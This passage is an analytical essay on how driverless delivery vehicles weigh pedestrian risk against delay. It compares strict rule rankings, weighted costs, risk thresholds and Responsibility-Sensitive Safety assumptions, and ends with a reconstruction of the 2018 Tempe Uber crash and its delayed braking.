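Engineers also call a strict ranking lexicographic, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, give the usual definition. Each trajectory has a list of costs c₁, c₂, and so on, with the most important first. Trajectory x is better than trajectory y if there is some level k at which

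cᵢ(x) = cᵢ(y) for every i < k, and cₖ(x) < cₖ(y)

Suppose a van approaches a parked car from behind while a man loads shopping into the car. The planner can choose among three trajectories, and its rules, in order of importance, are to avoid killing anyone, to stay in the lane and to avoid delay. The figures are invented. The last column adds up the risk of death, the time over the lane line and the delay, all converted to seconds of delay. At the official value, a one-in-a-billion chance of death equals 1.4 seconds of delay, and each second over the lane line is counted as one second of delay.

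| Trajectory | Chance of a death, per billion | Seconds over the lane line | Seconds of delay | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going at full speed | 200 | 0 | 0 | 280 |
| Slow down and move over | 12 | 2 | 4 | 22.8 |
| Stop until he has finished | 10 | 0 | 30 | 44 |

The weighted sum is lowest for slowing down and moving over. Under the strict ranking the van stops, because a risk of 10 in a billion is less than 12 in a billion and the planner never compares the other columns. If the company valued a death at a thousandth of the official figure, the sums would be about 0.3, 6 and 30, and the van would keep going at full speed. The ranking's main attraction is that it gives the same answer whatever value the company puts on a death. But it makes the van wait another 26 seconds to remove a risk of two in a billion, which a supporter of the single score would call a mistake.

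### Rulebooks

Real driving involves more than three rules, and engineers can't always say which of two rules matters more. In 2019 Censi and colleagues proposed a more flexible structure called a rulebook, and *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* sets out its definitions. A rule is a function that takes what the vehicle and everyone else did and returns a number. Zero means the vehicle complied fully, and a larger number means a worse violation. Being on time can be a rule, just like a traffic law.

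Each rule has its own measure of violation, so nobody has to convert collisions and lateness into a common unit, but the choice of measure still matters. One rulebook measures a collision with a pedestrian by the energy involved and another by the square of the impact speed, while Halder and colleagues record only whether a collision happens. With a yes-or-no measure, once a collision is unavoidable, hitting someone at 50 km/h is no worse under that rule than hitting them at 10 km/h. Lower-ranked rules would then determine whether the vehicle brakes.

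The rulebook also needs an order of priority. Two rules can have equal rank, or one can rank above the other, as avoiding collisions ranks above using the turn signals correctly. They can also be incomparable, meaning that the rulebook doesn't specify how they rank against each other. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks* gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example. For a grocery van, keeping the eggs intact and not holding up traffic might be another.

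Trajectory x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher-ranking rule that x breaks less badly. If the rules form a single list, this is the strict ranking defined above. If some rules are incomparable, the planner can end up with several trajectories, none better than the others. Halder and colleagues point out that it then needs another way to choose. A company could legitimately use on-time delivery to make that choice, since the remaining trajectories differ only on points that the rulebook leaves open.

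### Computing with a ranking

The most direct method is to solve for one rule at a time. The planner first finds the trajectories that violate the top rule as little as possible. It then narrows those to the ones that violate the second rule least, and so on down the list. This follows the definition exactly, but each extra rule adds another search, and a vehicle has to replan many times a second.

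Halder and colleagues tested strict ranking with 12 rules in 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. Planning took 4.9 seconds on average, during which a van at 45 km/h travels 61 metres. The planner found no acceptable trajectory in 51.3% of scenarios because it generated trajectories at random and discarded any that did worse on higher-ranked rules than the results already reached, so a different solver might do better.

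Veer and colleagues instead turn the ranking into a single reward. A trajectory either keeps a rule or breaks it, and keeping a rule earns more than keeping all the lower rules combined. With three rules, the rewards could be 4, 2 and 1. A trajectory that keeps only the top rule earns 4, while one that breaks it earns at most 3. Another term rewards keeping rules by a wider margin, but it is too small to change the order.

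Halder and colleagues extend this idea to rules that a vehicle can break by different amounts. They write the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time, such as "never overlap with another road user" or "eventually get past this point". The logic also gives a number for how far a trajectory falls short, and they sort these numbers into steps. In their main example a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. Collision is 0 or 1, lack of progress runs from 0 to 6 and straying from the lane from 0 to 3. The planner then minimises

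score = 32 × collision + 4 × lack of progress + straying

Lower scores are better. Overtaking and returning promptly to the lane scores 5, while overtaking without returning scores 6 or 7. Staying in the lane but making little progress scores 20, and hitting the vehicle scores 48. The worst possible trajectory without a collision scores 27, so no amount of progress can make up for a crash.

This method took 0.38 seconds on average in the 1,750 scenarios. Where the level-by-level method found an answer, the two methods' answers were almost equally good. Of the 12 rules, avoiding collisions ranked second, after the vehicle's physical limits, and the schedule ranked last. At one busy intersection, the simulated car moved aside for an ambulance, returned to its lane and braked hard when an impatient driver cut in.

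The planner isn't ready for a delivery van, though. It plans in steps of 0.2 seconds, so 0.38 seconds is still too slow, and Halder and colleagues have tested it only in simulation. It also assumes that everyone else will continue at their present speed. If a woman is standing at the kerb, the planner predicts that she will stay there, so passing her at full speed doesn't break the collision rule, however highly that rule is ranked.

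### When weights can stand in for a ranking

Since these methods end up with a weighted sum, an ordinary cost function with a very large weight on safety might do the same job. Many engineers use weights such as 100, 10 and 1 for this purpose. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) works out when such weights give the same trajectory as the ranking.

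How much weight a van must give to pedestrian safety depends partly on how the penalty for coming too close is calculated. Suppose a van should stay a certain distance from a pedestrian, and each metre closer would save it two seconds. If the penalty is proportional to the shortfall, any weight above two seconds per metre makes the van keep the full distance, and raising the weight further has no effect.

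Many planners square the shortfall instead, because this makes the problem smoother. If the van goes d metres too close, it saves 2d seconds and incurs a penalty of w × d². The penalty minus the time saved is lowest when d = 1/w. The van therefore ends up one centimetre too close with a weight of 100, and a tenth of a millimetre too close with a weight of 10,000. Raising the weight shrinks the violation but never eliminates it. Hajieghrary and colleagues prove a general version of this for any rule that the vehicle would gain by breaking. A centimetre hardly matters to a pedestrian, but a company that used squared penalties with modest weights couldn't claim that its planner follows a strict ranking.

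Even with proportional penalties, the right weights depend on how much the vehicle could gain by breaking each rule, which changes as it drives. Hajieghrary and colleagues calculated which weights would reproduce the ranking at each of 84 moments from recorded driving in 14 kinds of situation. In 11 of the 14, they found usable weights at the first moment sampled. In nine of those 11, the weights at the centre of the usable range were nearly equal or about 2 to 1 to 1, so a huge gap between levels was usually unnecessary.

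But they found no single set of weights that worked at every sampled moment in any of the 14 situations. In one episode, which they checked every tenth of a second, 9 of the 82 sets still worked at the next check, and none lasted longer than 0.3 seconds. Weights tended to fail when the rules actually constraining the vehicle changed, for example because another car came close enough to matter.

Hajieghrary and colleagues also tested a planner that uses fixed weights and switches to solving level by level when its pattern of rule-breaking changes. This change detected only 55% of the moments at which the weights had stopped working. The researchers work for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, and tested a research prototype in simulation. They counted the weights as failing if they changed the trajectory at all, even if the only difference was a less comfortable ride, so these failures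 aren't evidence of danger to anyone.

The proofs apply to convex problems, in which any blend of two allowed trajectories is also allowed. Choosing whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right isn't a convex problem, because the trajectory halfway between the two hits the obstacle. In general, no formula that gives each trajectory a single number can reproduce a strict ranking over costs that vary continuously. The weights 32, 4 and 1 work in every situation because Halder and colleagues first sorted the costs into a limited number of steps. A company that says its weights put safety first should be able to show how it rounds the costs, or how it checks the weights while the vehicle is moving, because the size of the safety weight alone proves very little.

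### Four ways past a group of pedestrians

The examples so far have mostly treated the danger of a trajectory as known. But a planner has to choose a trajectory before people's movements are certain, and those movements may depend on its choice. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks* gives an example of this in which a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and a group of pedestrians is walking on the sidewalk 25 metres ahead.

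There are four possibilities, with invented probabilities. There is a 98% chance that nobody enters the road whatever the car does, and a 0.1% chance that somebody enters it regardless, perhaps by tripping. There is a 0.9% chance that somebody will cross if the car slows at all, because they think it is giving way, and a 1% chance that somebody will cross only if it brakes harder than 3 m/s².

The top rule is to avoid hitting pedestrians, and the severity of a violation is the square of the impact speed in metres per second. Keeping to the lane comes next. Helping traffic flow and keeping passengers comfortable are at the bottom, and the rulebook ranks neither above the other.

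| Trajectory | Chance of hitting someone | Impact speed | Expected violation of the top rule | Other rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to 54 km/h | 0.1% | 54 km/h | 0.225 | none |
| Brake gently, at 1 m/s² | 1% | 48 km/h | 1.75 | traffic flow, slightly |
| Brake hard, at 4.5 m/s², to a stop | none | none | 0 | traffic flow, comfort |
| Keep to 54 km/h and move over 1 m | none | none | 0 | keeping to the lane |

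Gentle braking has the worst expected result, even though it seems like a sensible compromise. It lowers the impact speed a little but makes an impact ten times as likely, because it encourages people to cross in front of a car that can't stop in time. Under the injury formula used earlier, reducing the impact speed from 54 km/h to 48 km/h lowers the risk of serious injury from about 64% to 50%, which is far too little to offset the extra collisions. A planner that assumed pedestrians would behave the same whatever the car did would fail to predict those collisions.

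If the planner accepts no expected violation of any rule, hard braking and moving over tie at the top level. The next rule is to keep to the lane, so the car brakes to a stop. If the engineers allow it to stray by a metre, it moves over instead and carries on at 54 km/h. The example includes no oncoming traffic and no car behind, but leaving the lane can be dangerous. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks* mentions a Tesla in Romania that hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen into the road.

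The car can also choose either of the other two trajectories. If the engineers accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, it keeps its speed and stays in its lane. If they consider only the worst case and accept impacts at up to, say, 50 km/h, it brakes gently. The order of the rules is the same in every case, so all four trajectories are consistent with putting pedestrians first.

### Checking the order against human judgement

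Someone also has to order the rules below the top one, unless the law has already done so. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that tests driving software against a rulebook and compared the rulebook with people's judgements. They collected 19 rules. Because these allow more than 10³⁵ possible orders, they sorted the rules into seven groups and ranked the groups. Avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable road come first, while progress and comfort come last. Users can change the order, for example to move progress up for an ambulance on a call.

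They tested the order on an existing collection of 92 traffic scenarios, in which people had compared possible trajectories two at a time. The rulebook agreed with the majority on 80.9% of pairs. A statistical model trained on the judgements agreed on 82.3%, but it is harder to read than a list. A typical individual in the original study agreed with the majority about 84% of the time, only slightly more often than the rulebook.

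Chang and colleagues then fitted the order to the judgements for each scenario. Their software tries swapping every pair of groups, keeps the swap that most improves agreement, and repeats this until no swap helps. The group containing the collision rules always stayed at the top. Agreement rose to about 86%, but they seem to have scored each order on the same judgements they used to fit it, which would exaggerate the improvement.

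One change is relevant to sidewalks and shopping streets. When several pedestrians walked up close to the vehicle, the original order ranked changing lanes higher because it gave them more room. Most people wanted the vehicle to hold its course, since the pedestrians had chosen to come close and others would find a sudden swerve harder to predict. The fitted order therefore put predictability above keeping a wide distance.

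The results provide no evidence about the main question, however, because nobody in the test had to choose between a quicker trip and a safer one. The researchers left out the rules for progress and comfort because the collection didn't have what they needed to include them. They argue that rules at the bottom of the list wouldn't have reduced the agreement, which is reasonable because such rules only break ties. But they are assuming that progress belongs at the bottom.

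The tests also weaken the claim that anyone can audit a ranking by reading it. When Chang and colleagues changed the rule about staying on the correct side of the road to use only the vehicle's centre instead of its whole outline, the rulebook's preference reversed for 69 pairs of trajectories. Changing how they classified vehicles as in front or to the side reversed only 23 preferences, but it changed which rule decided the preference in 251 cases. Neither change would appear in a plain list of the rules, so an auditor would also have to read the formulas.

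The driving tests used 200 ordinary scenarios and 27 near-accident scenarios based on crash reports from California, with software that searches for conditions in which a driving program breaks rules. One program followed a set path using simple control rules, and the other had learned to drive by reinforcement learning. In ordinary traffic without pedestrians, the simple program broke at least one rule in 77% of runs, compared with 97% for the trained one. In the near-accidents, both broke something almost every time, but the ranking showed that the trained program's violations were less serious, which a simple count would have missed. On a scale where 1 means breaking every rule, the trained program averaged 0.25 without pedestrians or cyclists and 0.11 with them, against 0.47 and 0.27 for the simple one. These figures aren't crash rates, because the software searched for failures and counted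 drifting from the centre of a lane as one.

### The risk of moving at all

The main objection to a strict ranking is that, taken literally, it would keep the van in the depot, because a parked van poses the least risk to pedestrians. Vehicles that stop and fail to move again when people are nearby have a milder form of the same problem.

Even if someone orders the van to set off, a planner that ranks risk to people first would minimise that risk, and the other 11 or 18 rules would have almost no effect. Those rules matter only when trajectories tie on risk, and because risk varies continuously, two trajectories almost never carry exactly the same amount. Halder and colleagues give the example of one trajectory with costs of 3.005 and 100 and another with costs of 3.006 and 2. The first trajectory ranks higher because its first cost is 0.001 lower, however large its second cost becomes.

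Supporters reply that the planner should ignore risks below some threshold. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks* replaces each rule with

violation = max(risk − threshold, 0)

Every trajectory with a risk below the threshold then counts as fully compliant, and the vehicle chooses among them using the lower rules. The steps that Halder and colleagues use have a similar effect, since two costs within the same step count as equal. This solves the problem of the parked van. People also accept thresholds elsewhere. Few would say that a driver who takes a child to school at a careful speed has put punctuality above pedestrians' lives.

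But whoever chooses the threshold has to decide how much risk is acceptable for the sake of the delivery, and the ranking was supposed to avoid that decision. In the example with the group of pedestrians, suppose that the planner uses the expected violation and the car must stay in its lane. With the rules in the same order, the car stops if the threshold is zero and doesn't slow down at all if it is 0.225.

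A risk threshold implies a dollar value for preventing a death. The van that slows down past parked cars loses four seconds, which costs about 3.3 cents. If it slows only when the risk of killing someone exceeds 1 in 350 million, the implied value is 350 million times 3.3 cents, or about $11.7 million. The table compares this with a ten-minute wait behind an obstruction, which costs $5 at the same rate. The table assumes that slowing or waiting removes the whole risk.

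| Risk of a death that the planner ignores | Implied value of preventing a death, four-second delay | Implied value, ten-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 35 million | $1.2 million | $175 million |
| 1 in 350 million | $11.7 million | $1.75 billion |
| 1 in 3.5 billion | $117 million | $17.5 billion |

A threshold can hide commercial pressure just as a weight can. A company that relaxed its threshold from 1 in 350 million to 1 in 35 million would cut the implied value of a life by 90% while still ranking people strictly above the delivery.

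The two columns also differ by a factor of 150, and supporters of the single score want to remove such mismatches. Supporters of the ranking can answer that the mismatch is intended, because the man loading his shopping has a claim not to face more than a certain risk, and a more urgent delivery doesn't weaken that claim. I think this is a good argument for limiting the risk to any one person, but it doesn't establish what the limit should be.

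The effect of a risk threshold also depends on the length of the plan it applies to. At 30 km/h, a 700 m trip contains 28 three-second stretches. A planner that applies the threshold to each stretch separately could accept 28 times the threshold over the whole trip while still counting every stretch as fully safe. A threshold therefore means little unless the company also states the time or distance it covers.

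Once the risk is below the threshold, nothing in the ranking makes the planner reduce it further, even if doing so would delay the van by only half a second. Engineers could fix this by weighing the remaining risk against delay, as the Munich planner does below its cap. This matters for delivery vans because nearly all their encounters with people carry only small risks. The thresholds determine how fast a company's vans pass parked cars, so readers can't work out that speed if the company publishes only the order of its rules.

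## Driving by stated assumptions about what others will do

A careful driver slows down outside a school because a child may run into the road, but doesn't stop at every green light in case somebody on the side street runs a red one, although that happens too. Nobody could drive while guarding against everything conceivable, so good drivers guard against what is reasonably foreseeable, and courts apply much the same test for reasonable care. Supporters of the third view want engineers to write these expectations down as numbers, and regulators to agree to them. The vehicle then has to drive so that it won't cause a crash as long as those expectations hold.

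The numbers in these assumptions are easier to check than those in the other two approaches. A researcher can measure how fast a six-year-old runs, and a city official can say whether a van should be designed to allow for that speed. A single score may depend on whether a pedestrian steps out once in 17 million passes, and a strict ranking needs a threshold for risks just as small.

Stated assumptions might also replace some road testing. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) calculated that a vehicle would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that it has a thousandth of the human rate of fatal crashes. The fleet of 30,000 vans in the earlier examples would need about 157 years to cover that distance, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. The three researchers, who worked for Mobileye, proposed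 proving mathematically that the planner never causes a crash.

### Five rules and a safe distance

They called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns five rules into formulas:

1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into whatever is ahead.
2. Leave other vehicles enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Don't rely on having priority, because others may fail to give way.
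4. Take extra care where something blocks the view.
5. Prevent any crash you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

For the first rule, the smallest safe distance between a vehicle and whatever is ahead of it in its lane is

d_min = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The symbols mean:

- v_r is the speed of the vehicle behind, and v_f is the speed of the one in front.
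- ρ (rho) is the response time of the vehicle behind.
- a is the most that it may accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least that it will brake afterwards.
- b_max is the hardest that the vehicle in front might brake.

The first two terms give the distance the vehicle behind covers before it brakes, on the pessimistic assumption that it speeds up the whole time. The third is its braking distance. The last is the distance the vehicle in front covers while it brakes, which gives the vehicle behind extra room.

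When the distance falls below d_min, the vehicle behind has ρ seconds to react. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped, and it must not set off while the distance is still too short. A vehicle that starts at a safe distance and always responds this way can't hit the one in front, because d_min includes room for the response. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this for movement along a lane, using software that checks mathematical proofs.

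The proof fails if the vehicle in front brakes harder than b_max or reverses. Engineers could set b_max so high that no vehicle would exceed it, but the van would then have to treat every moving car ahead as if it were standing still and leave very large gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and argue that regulators should set the values.

### How hard the van can brake

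Suppose a van is travelling at 30 km/h (8.33 m/s) and a person is standing in the road ahead. The last term is zero because the person isn't moving. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, possible acceleration of 2 m/s² during it, and braking of 4 m/s², the safe distance is

8.33 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² + (8.33 + 2 × 0.5)² / (2 × 4) ≈ 15.3 m

With braking of 6 m/s², the van's stopping distance is 11.7 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also allow for some movement by the person. Someone standing on a residential street could start walking, and would cover 50 cm given the same response time and a rate of 2 m/s² for both speeding up and stopping. The van must therefore be able to stop more than 50 cm from where the person was standing.

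In *Handling residual risk in traffic situations with occluded road users* (2022), Gassmann, Dey and colleagues at Intel Labs tried several sets of values on a simulated car. The table shows the formula's results for three of these sets and for the two examples above.

| Values | Response time | Acceleration during it | Braking | Safe distance at 30 km/h | Safe distance at 45 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
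| Example, moderate braking | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 15.3 m | 29.3 m |
| Example, firm braking | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 11.7 m | 21.7 m |
| Chinese standard | 0.2 s | 1.8 m/s² | 3.6 m/s² | 12.2 m | 25.5 m |
| "Assertive" | 0.1 s | 1.8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 6.9 m | 14.7 m |
| "Very assertive" | 0.1 s | none | 10.5 m/s² | 4.1 m | 8.7 m |

A company could use any row and truthfully say that its vans follow RSS. The last row assumes harder braking than most road vehicles can manage, so it hardly fits the description in *ScenePilot* (2026) of the model's safe distances as intentionally conservative.

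The braking rate the van assumes affects how quickly it can make a delivery. On a bend where it can see only 12 m ahead, assuming it can brake at 4 m/s² limits it to about 26 km/h, while assuming 6 m/s² allows about 31 km/h. Braking at 6 m/s² may be possible on a dry road but not on a wet one. If the van keeps a distance of 11.7 m but can brake at only 4 m/s², it could hit the person at up to 19 km/h. An inspector can at least test the braking assumption on a track, with a full load and worn tyres, which is harder to do with the weight given to delay.

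### People behind parked cars

The fourth rule covers people the van can't see. Under RSS, the van must assume that any hidden spot might contain someone moving at any speed, unless that person's behaviour would count as unreasonable under the model. How slowly the van must pass parked cars therefore depends on the definition of unreasonable behaviour.

A simplified calculation shows how the rule can cap speed. Suppose a person comes out from behind a parked car at speed u and has to cross a gap g before reaching the van's path. The front of the van will miss them if it either stops short or gets past before they arrive. For one of these to be possible wherever the van is when the person appears, its stopping distance must be no longer than the distance it covers at full speed while they cross the gap. With reaction time t and braking rate a, this gives

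v ≤ 2a × (g / u − t)

The table uses a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s².

| Gap between the hidden person and the van's path | Top speed if they walk at 5 km/h | Top speed if they run at 10 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 10 km/h | none is low enough |
| 1.5 m | 25 km/h | 2 km/h |
| 2 m | 41 km/h | 10 km/h |

With a gap of one metre, a running child reaches the van's path before the van has reacted. Moving half a metre further away raises the van's speed limit for a walking pedestrian from 25 to 41 km/h. The calculation ignores people who run into the side of the van.

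Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, developed a more detailed speed limit for this situation. They found that even without worst-case assumptions, a vehicle would have to drive much more slowly to avoid collisions. They also note that standard tests of emergency braking use a child dummy moving at 5 km/h, although young children can run twice as fast. In the table, doubling the child's speed cuts the permitted vehicle speed at a two-metre gap from 41 km/h to 10 km/h.

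RSS is unclear about this case. In the 2017 paper, a car may assume that a hidden pedestrian won't cut in front of it, which would remove the speed cap. But Graubohm and colleagues found a much stricter test in another RSS publication. Under that test, the vehicle avoids responsibility only if it stops accelerating once the pedestrian is visible and its average speed from then until impact is lower than the pedestrian's. For the child running at 10 km/h across a one-metre gap, the van would have to be travelling at less than 10 km/h before the child appeared.

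Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) makes the assumption depend on the street. Drivers needn't expect people to jump out into a main road, but they should expect it near a school or in a residential neighbourhood, especially beside parked cars. This is sensible, but a vehicle's planner needs numbers, and many delivery streets have both fast traffic and children.

Gassmann and colleagues showed one way to program the rule. Their software works out which parts of each lane the car can't see, places imaginary vehicles at the edges of those areas, and applies the RSS formulas to them as though they were real. In one simulated town, the assertive values made the car brake later and harder, and it seems to have taken longer to get through. The researchers concluded that cautious values may sometimes improve traffic flow. But the imaginary vehicles followed lanes, and a child between two parked cars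 is harder to represent.

A driverless truck can also block pedestrians' view of other approaching vehicles, as *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026) found in a virtual-reality experiment. A delivery van that stops to let someone cross may therefore hide a car approaching in the next lane.

### What the IEEE standard leaves open

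The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published IEEE 2846 in April 2022, a standard that lists common driving situations and the assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in each. It applies to road vehicles, so it covers delivery vans but apparently not sidewalk robots.

For example, when a pedestrian crosses the van's path, even against the signal, the developer has to assume a maximum walking or running speed, rate of turning and response time. An overview of the standard by IEEE (2022) gives these limits as symbols, without values. The overview includes hidden road users only at intersections, not beside a row of parked cars.

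The values could differ widely. The overview lists published measurements of pedestrian speed, including an average of 1.5 m/s at a crosswalk and a maximum of 4.6 m/s for jaywalkers. Another listed maximum is 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of the fastest sprinter ever recorded. With a two-metre gap, the speed formula above allows the van to travel at 36 km/h if hidden people move at 1.5 m/s, but does not allow it to move if they move at 4.6 m/s.

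The standard defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Children run into roads at a measurable rate, so a company would find it hard to exclude this behaviour. But the definition doesn't specify how rare an event must be before a developer can ignore it. Gassmann and colleagues faced this problem with hidden vehicles on a highway. Covering 99.73% of cases meant allowing for a vehicle travelling at 87 km/h. Covering 99.99% meant allowing for 68 km/h, and covering 99.9999% meant allowing for 20 km/h. More data would make those speeds more accurate, but someone would still have to choose the percentage.

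In a status report, IEEE (2026) announced an amendment, 2846a, that extends the standard to more situations and more kinds of road user. The approved draft was on sale in May, and the working group planned to reissue it formally over the summer. A companion guide, IEEE 3321, explains how developers can find and justify values but leaves the choice to them. All eight voting members of the working group are companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber. Regulators occasionally attend as observers.

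According to *WG*, the IEEE working group's web page, the standard doesn't cover errors in detecting people or predicting their movements, and doesn't guarantee that a vehicle is safe overall. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) adds that the standard includes no procedure for checking compliance and doesn't prescribe how the vehicle should behave. Two compliant vehicles could still collide, for instance if each expects the other to brake. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes adding the opposite kind of assumption, about what people nearby may expect from the vehicle. This would be useful at a crossing, where a pedestrian has to guess whether the van will stop.

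### Blame and harm

The most serious objection is that a vehicle can injure somebody without being to blame. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian on the sidewalk who has a red light while a vehicle approaches on green. The vehicle may drive at normal speed on the assumption that she will stay there. It must brake if she steps out when it is at least the safe distance away, but if she steps out when it is closer and it hits her, it isn't responsible.

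Because the safe distance grows with speed, a faster van is blameless in more cases. With firm braking, the distance is about 12 m at 30 km/h and 22 m at 45 km/h. If both speeds are legal and a pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead, only the faster van hits her. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), that van isn't responsible, because she stepped out inside its safe distance. A company that judged its vans only by whether they were at fault would see no reason to choose the lower speed.

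Some people are also more likely to break the assumptions. Children run out without looking, as one did in front of a Waymo car in Santa Monica in early 2026. Graubohm and colleagues note that drivers in Germany may trust other people to follow traffic rules only if those people are adults who show no clear signs of impaired judgement. A planner that applied one assumption to everybody would be less careful than drivers in Germany are required to be.

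Falls are a problem even on a residential street, where RSS gives pedestrians priority. The 50 cm circle around a standing person allows for a first step, but an adult who trips can land well outside it. People who turn back, perhaps for a dropped phone, break the assumption that a pedestrian will keep walking in a roughly straight line. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) deals with this by treating anyone on the road ahead as at risk if they are within twice the vehicle's braking distance. This distance is about 12 m at 30 km/h with firm braking, and the rule includes people who are walking away from the van's path.

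Shashua (2017), in *Paving the way toward safer roads for all*, rejected the claim that RSS exists to protect manufacturers from liability. He wrote that human judgement "includes avoiding accidents and not merely avoiding blame". Right of way never entitles the vehicle to hit someone. Under the fifth rule, it must swerve or brake even when another person created the danger, provided that this doesn't cause a second crash, and it may cross a solid line to do so. These rules do protect people, but mostly after the danger has appeared. In the red-light example, the van travelling at 45 km/h brakes as hard as it can and still hits the pedestrian.

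The choice of model can even affect who is judged responsible. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out that a vehicle can be at fault under RSS for departing from the required response, even when the departure helped other people. For instance, a van might speed up to get out of a running child's path. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests for disagreements about responsibility by replaying each simulated conflict with three reference drivers. One follows RSS, while the other two represent the competent and careful human driver that some regulations use as a standard.

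A better reply to the objection is that every approach leaves some people unprotected, and this one at least makes clear who they are. If a company states that its vans allow for hidden children running at up to 7 km/h, parents and regulators know that a faster child is at risk and can demand a higher figure. RSS runs as a separate check on the planner, so a company can also choose to add a penalty for expected harm that slows the van further, but RSS doesn't require this. Mobileye's own target for driving decisions is zero crashes caused by its vehicles, and a fleet could meet that target while still hitting every child who ran faster than the agreed speed.

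Whoever sets the assumptions therefore has to consider injuries, because the formulas applied afterwards don't account for them. Mobileye wants regulators to define "reasonable risk" and, with it, the balance between safety and efficiency. Its example is a residential street with cars parked on both sides, where the safest vehicle would drive so slowly that it blocked traffic, which no human driver does. Graubohm and colleagues agree that developers shouldn't make this decision alone.

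A regulator who required vans to allow for children running at 10 km/h instead of 5 would lower the speed limit at a two-metre gap from 41 km/h to 10. That would add 29 seconds for every 100 m of parked cars, or about 24 cents at $30 an hour. To decide whether this was reasonable, the regulator would need to estimate how many injuries it would prevent and weigh them against the delay, the same comparison that supporters of a single score want engineers to make.

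## Whether the push to keep moving has hurt people

Regulators can start with cases in which driverless vehicles have hurt people to estimate how many injuries a slower or more patient vehicle would prevent. They can also use these cases to test the common suspicion that pressure to keep moving makes the vehicles less careful around people.

A crash alone doesn't show that the push to keep moving hurt someone. If the software never detects a person, the vehicle may hit them however its planner weighs delay. The evidence is strong only if the software had detected a danger, or had good evidence of one, and some rule or setting then held back the safer action to keep the vehicle moving, keep the ride smooth or avoid blocking traffic. Failures to detect a person and failures to act on a danger can overlap, because engineers also decide how much evidence the software needs before it treats something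 as a person.

The best-documented cases involve passenger cars.

### Braking held back in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an Uber employee at the wheel to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board, a US federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

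The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 m away and travelling at 71 km/h. With firm braking it could have stopped in less than 40 m. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the history of her movements. Without that history, it predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. Its designers also hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

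Up to this point the software had failed to recognise her and predict her path. The last second and a half went as follows:

- At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified her as an unknown, stationary object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her.
- At 1.2 seconds, it classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path. The car could no longer steer around her, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the system allowed.
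- For the next second, the software deliberately held back from emergency braking while the car covered another 19 m.
- At 0.2 seconds, it sounded an alarm and started a plan to slow down gradually.
- At 0.02 seconds, the employee took the steering wheel. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

The car had lost some speed by then, but largely because its route included a right turn at the next intersection.

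Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It applied in emergencies, which Uber defined as situations that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. During the delay, the software checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the employee could take over. The car did not alert her when the delay began. Uber told investigators it worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

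After the delay, the software only braked at its permitted maximum if doing so would prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed gently, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact. Halder and colleagues' yes-or-no collision rule has the same flaw.

The table shows estimates of what braking from 1.2 seconds before impact could have achieved. They use the speeds in the NTSB's report and the injury formula from earlier, and assume that the car was already slowing at about 1 m/s² for its turn.

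| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed | Risk of serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 63 km/h | 80% |
| Up to 7 m/s², within the jerk limit at the time | 50 km/h | 55% |
| Up to 7 m/s², within the limit that Uber adopted later | 35 km/h | 24% |
| The hardest that the road allowed, after 0.2 seconds | 20 km/h | 7% |

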